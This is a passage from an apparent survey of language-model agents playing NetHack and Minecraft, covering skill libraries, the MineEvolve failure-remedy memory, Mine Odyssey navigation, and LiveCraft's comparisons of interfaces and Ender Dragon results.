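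The contrast is sharper under generalised advantage estimation. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discounting, the temporal-difference error at the staircase has a weight of $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ in the advantage estimate for the first of four skills. For the first of 160 key presses, the weight would be $0.95^{159} \approx 0.0003$, even if the stretch were long enough to include both that key press and the staircase.

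But skills changed more than the delay. They also make exploration easier, because an agent that picks skills at random will sometimes explore and then take the stairs, while one that presses random keys seldom reaches the stairs. Agents with skills can also fight and find paths competently from the start, because the skills' code handles both. And because a skill can last many game steps, the same number of updates gave these agents more play to learn from. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* does not separate these causes. One useful test would be to train the single-command agents on stretches long enough to cover as much of the game as 16 skills do.

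The small models improved further when the researchers first trained them to copy 1,024 games in which Gemma-4-31B used the skills, then continued with PPO. Qwen's progression rose to 5.25%, slightly above the 4.64% that GPT-5 achieved with the same skills and no additional training. The margin is small for the number of games, but Qwen, with 4 billion weights, had at least caught up with a far larger model in this setting.

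Some of what Llama learned in NetHack carried over to small MiniHack levels it had not trained on. Its average success rate there rose from 56.5% to 61.8% when it used skills, and from 12.2% to 24.8% when it used single commands. After training, Llama with skills did worse on a task that requires finding a wand of death and using it on a minotaur. Training on game score had provided little reward for doing this.

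### Minecraft planners with skills and memory

In Minecraft, researchers adopted ready-made skills earlier. Voyager, from 2023, chose its own tasks, wrote programs to carry them out and saved the working ones in a library, so it could reuse them as steps in new tasks. GITM (Ghost in the Minecraft), from the same year, combined written knowledge with a memory and structured actions. Both relied on explicit information about the game's state. JARVIS-1 planned from screen images and kept a memory of both images and text.

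These agents mostly reused past successes. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes a system that also learns from failures. A language model divides a goal such as an iron pickaxe into sub-goals, and a separate network called STEVE-1, which follows short instructions, carries them out. The weights of both stay fixed. After each sub-goal, the system updates what it knows in four steps:

1. **Record what happened.** The record includes changes in position and inventory, the type of failure, and whether the agent was stuck.
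2. **Write a lesson.** A series of successes becomes a skill, with its steps and the conditions it requires. Repeated failures become a remedy, which names a warning sign and a repair.
3. **Check the lesson.** The system rejects advice that is vague, impossible to carry out or in conflict with lessons it already trusts. "Try again" would fail this check.
4. **Repair the plan.** If the agent keeps failing, the model rewrites only the unfinished part of the plan with the help of stored lessons.

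If the agent tries to make a tool without a crafting table, for example, the remedy is to add one to the plan. This is a simple form of credit assignment, since it traces the failure to an omitted step. It works quickly because the system records the type of failure and the model already knows a lot about crafting.

To decide whether an agent is stuck, the system calculates a progress score. In simplified notation, it is

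$$p = w_x \frac{V}{\epsilon_x + V} + w_v \frac{N}{\epsilon_v + N} + w_g\, p_{\text{goal}}$$

where $V$ measures how much the agent's position varied, $N$ is the size of the change in its inventory, and $p_{\text{goal}}$ is progress specific to the task, such as how far an ingot has smelted. The $w$ terms are weights and the $\epsilon$ terms are small constants. An agent that walks into a wall scores close to zero on all three parts. One that runs in circles through a cave gets credit for movement, however, so the score can miss an agent that is lost. A second rule, based on the share of recent sub-goals that failed, can still catch it.

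*MineEvolve* reports results on 70 tasks from MCU, the collection by Zheng and colleagues. The agent started each task with nothing and received structured information about the game as well as images. The table shows success rates when GPT-5.5 did the planning. The 28 easier tasks involve wooden, stone and golden items, and the 42 harder ones involve iron, redstone (used for circuits), diamonds and armour.

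| System | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 61.3% | 11.9% | 31.7% |
| JARVIS-1 | 72.4% | 25.1% | 44.0% |
| Optimus-1 | 75.3% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Optimus-2 | 75.6% | 35.7% | 51.7% |
| MineEvolve | 77.0% | 40.2% | 54.9% |

MineEvolve led overall with each of the five planning models, but its advantage over Optimus-2 was sometimes under half a point. Optimus-2 also uses a different network to carry out its plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

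MineEvolve compared remedies based on three kinds of feedback, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner. Remedies based only on whether a sub-goal had succeeded led to 27.1% success on the harder tasks. Free-form reflections on what had happened raised this to 30.0%, and detailed records raised it to 37.1%. On the diamond tasks, success rose from 10.3% to 17.1%. Remedies alone also helped more than skills alone, so knowing why an attempt failed was evidently more useful than a list of what had worked before.

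### Mine Odyssey: finding the way without monsters

In Mine Odyssey, the agent walks through reconstructions of real places, with no crafting or combat. Cao and colleagues keep the world in permanent daylight, without hostile monsters. The agent works from screenshots and an in-game map, and can write short programs that press keys for it. The world keeps running while the model thinks, but little can happen to the player.

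Under these conditions, the best models do well. GPT-6 Astra completed more than four fifths of the tasks and needed 106 decisions per task on average. Claude Opus 5.5 came second and needed 251. Weaker models often failed early, and in more than half of all failed attempts the agent never reached its first stop.

Many failures happened because agents kept trying a bad route. In the reconstruction of the White House, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised that a passage was blocked but spent another 143 minutes going back through the same few rooms. GPT-6 Astra came through the same doorway, looked around and found a way past in 2.4 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about half of its decisions during long stays around a single spot, often reopening the map or processing screenshots.

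Cao and colleagues marked the route with a green trail on the ground for two of the weaker models. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, or about five tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash's stayed the same. Displaying the player's position, a small local map and more distant markers raised their success rates by 6.1 and 4.0 points, respectively. These models may have had more trouble keeping track of where they were than choosing a path.

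### LiveCraft: one game through several interfaces

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also tests models on survival, and varies the interface while keeping the tasks the same. The default set has 29 tasks. Eight are stages on the way to the Ender Dragon, such as making iron tools or finding diamonds, and the model starts each with suitable equipment. One is the whole game, in which the model starts with nothing and plays for up to ten hours. The other 20 are maps made by Minecraft players, including mazes, puzzles and obstacle courses. A program checks the game's state and gives partial credit for each checkpoint reached.

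The agents played through three interfaces:

- **Screen:** The agent sees screenshots and uses a keyboard and mouse.
- **Basic tools:** The agent reads a text description and gives commands such as "mine this block" or "craft this item". It also has a map of places it has seen and a notebook.
- **Macro tools:** A single command can find and collect a number of blocks, make an item along with everything it requires, or carry out part of the dragon fight. These tools also reveal ore hidden behind rock, and they make the player eat and avoid danger automatically.

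With each interface, the world either paused or kept running while the model thought. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score in all six settings. The table gives its average scores out of 100.

| Interface | World while the model thinks | Eight stages | Player-made maps | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Runs | 30.3 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| Screen | Pauses | 38.4 | 5.4 | 40.8 |
| Basic tools | Runs | 51.2 | 28.4 | 48.7 |
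| Basic tools | Pauses | 81.0 | 31.1 | 59.2 |
| Macro tools | Runs | 98.9 | 39.6 | 89.5 |
| Macro tools | Pauses | 94.1 | 40.2 | 96.1 |

Each agent played each task only once per setting, so small differences mean little, but the effect of the interface is far too large to be chance. None of the four models fully completed any of the 29 tasks with a running world and screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven of the eight stages with Macro tools, and needed 48 decisions per stage instead of 188.

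The tools helped much less outside the part of the game they were designed for. In a world that kept running, moving from Basic to Macro tools added 48 points to Claude Opus 5.5's stage average, but only 11 to its average on the player-made maps. On maps that require quick reactions, such as obstacle courses, the four models averaged no more than 5 points with any interface unless the world paused.

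### Seeing, acting and remembering

Basic tools change both what the agent sees and how it acts. Xie and colleagues separated these two effects on the eight stages, with the world paused.

| What the agent sees | How it acts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| Text | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 |
| Screenshots | Basic tools | 32.6 | 16.0 |
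| Text | Basic tools | 81.0 | 75.7 |

Neither change alone helped Claude Opus 5.5, but the two together more than doubled its score. A command to mine a block is of little use to an agent that can't locate the block, and knowing the block's position doesn't help much if the agent can't steer towards it. Using tools with screenshots was also awkward because the agent had to name its targets by their position in the image.

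Memory may be another weakness. Agents that used screenshots in a running world earned 13.1 of their final 20.6 points in the first quarter of a stage and 3.5 in the second half. Agents with Basic tools gained 12.6 points in the second half. Xie and colleagues point out that Basic tools include a map and notes, while the other agents had to remember what they had seen. But Basic tools also make movement and crafting easier, so the difference doesn't show that memory was the cause.

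Pausing the world reduced the death rate in the screenshot runs from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time, but no model completed a stage.

GPT-6 Astra had a different problem, a tendency to stop early. On the stages, it chose to end all 16 of its screenshot runs with most of the time unused. In one attempt at the whole game with Basic tools, it stopped after half an hour and scored 7.9. In another, with the world paused, it used all ten hours and scored 43.4. Its low average is therefore partly due to stopping early. It led in Mine Odyssey, where it only had to walk to a list of places.

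Baker and colleagues' VPT agent is much smaller than these language models, but it found a diamond in almost 20% of ten-minute games using a mouse and keyboard. In LiveCraft's diamond stage, no model using screenshots passed more than 20% of the checkpoints in up to two hours, even with prepared equipment. The two percentages measure different things, but the results suggest that training on human play still gives a large advantage in controlling the game precisely.

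### The Ender Dragon

In Xie and colleagues' main experiment, only one of the 24 attempts at the whole game defeated the Ender Dragon. Claude Opus 5.5 made that attempt, starting with nothing and using Macro tools in a world that paused while the model generated its response. It passed 73 of the 76 checkpoints, so the attempt does not count as a full solution of the task. Under the same conditions, the other three models passed between 63% and 84% of the checkpoints.

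The model had to keep deciding what to collect and when to move on throughout a long game. Its tools carried out much of the remaining work, with commands for locating the stronghold that contains the portal to the dragon, destroying the crystals that heal the dragon, and shooting the dragon. The agent also did not need to discover the route, because Minecraft's progression is well documented and the names of the tools reveal many of the steps.

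A team of agents based on Gemini 4 Argon also beat Minecraft in 2026. In LiveCraft, however, where models play using screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, none of them passed a single checkpoint in the dragon stage, even when the world paused and they started the stage with everything prepared.
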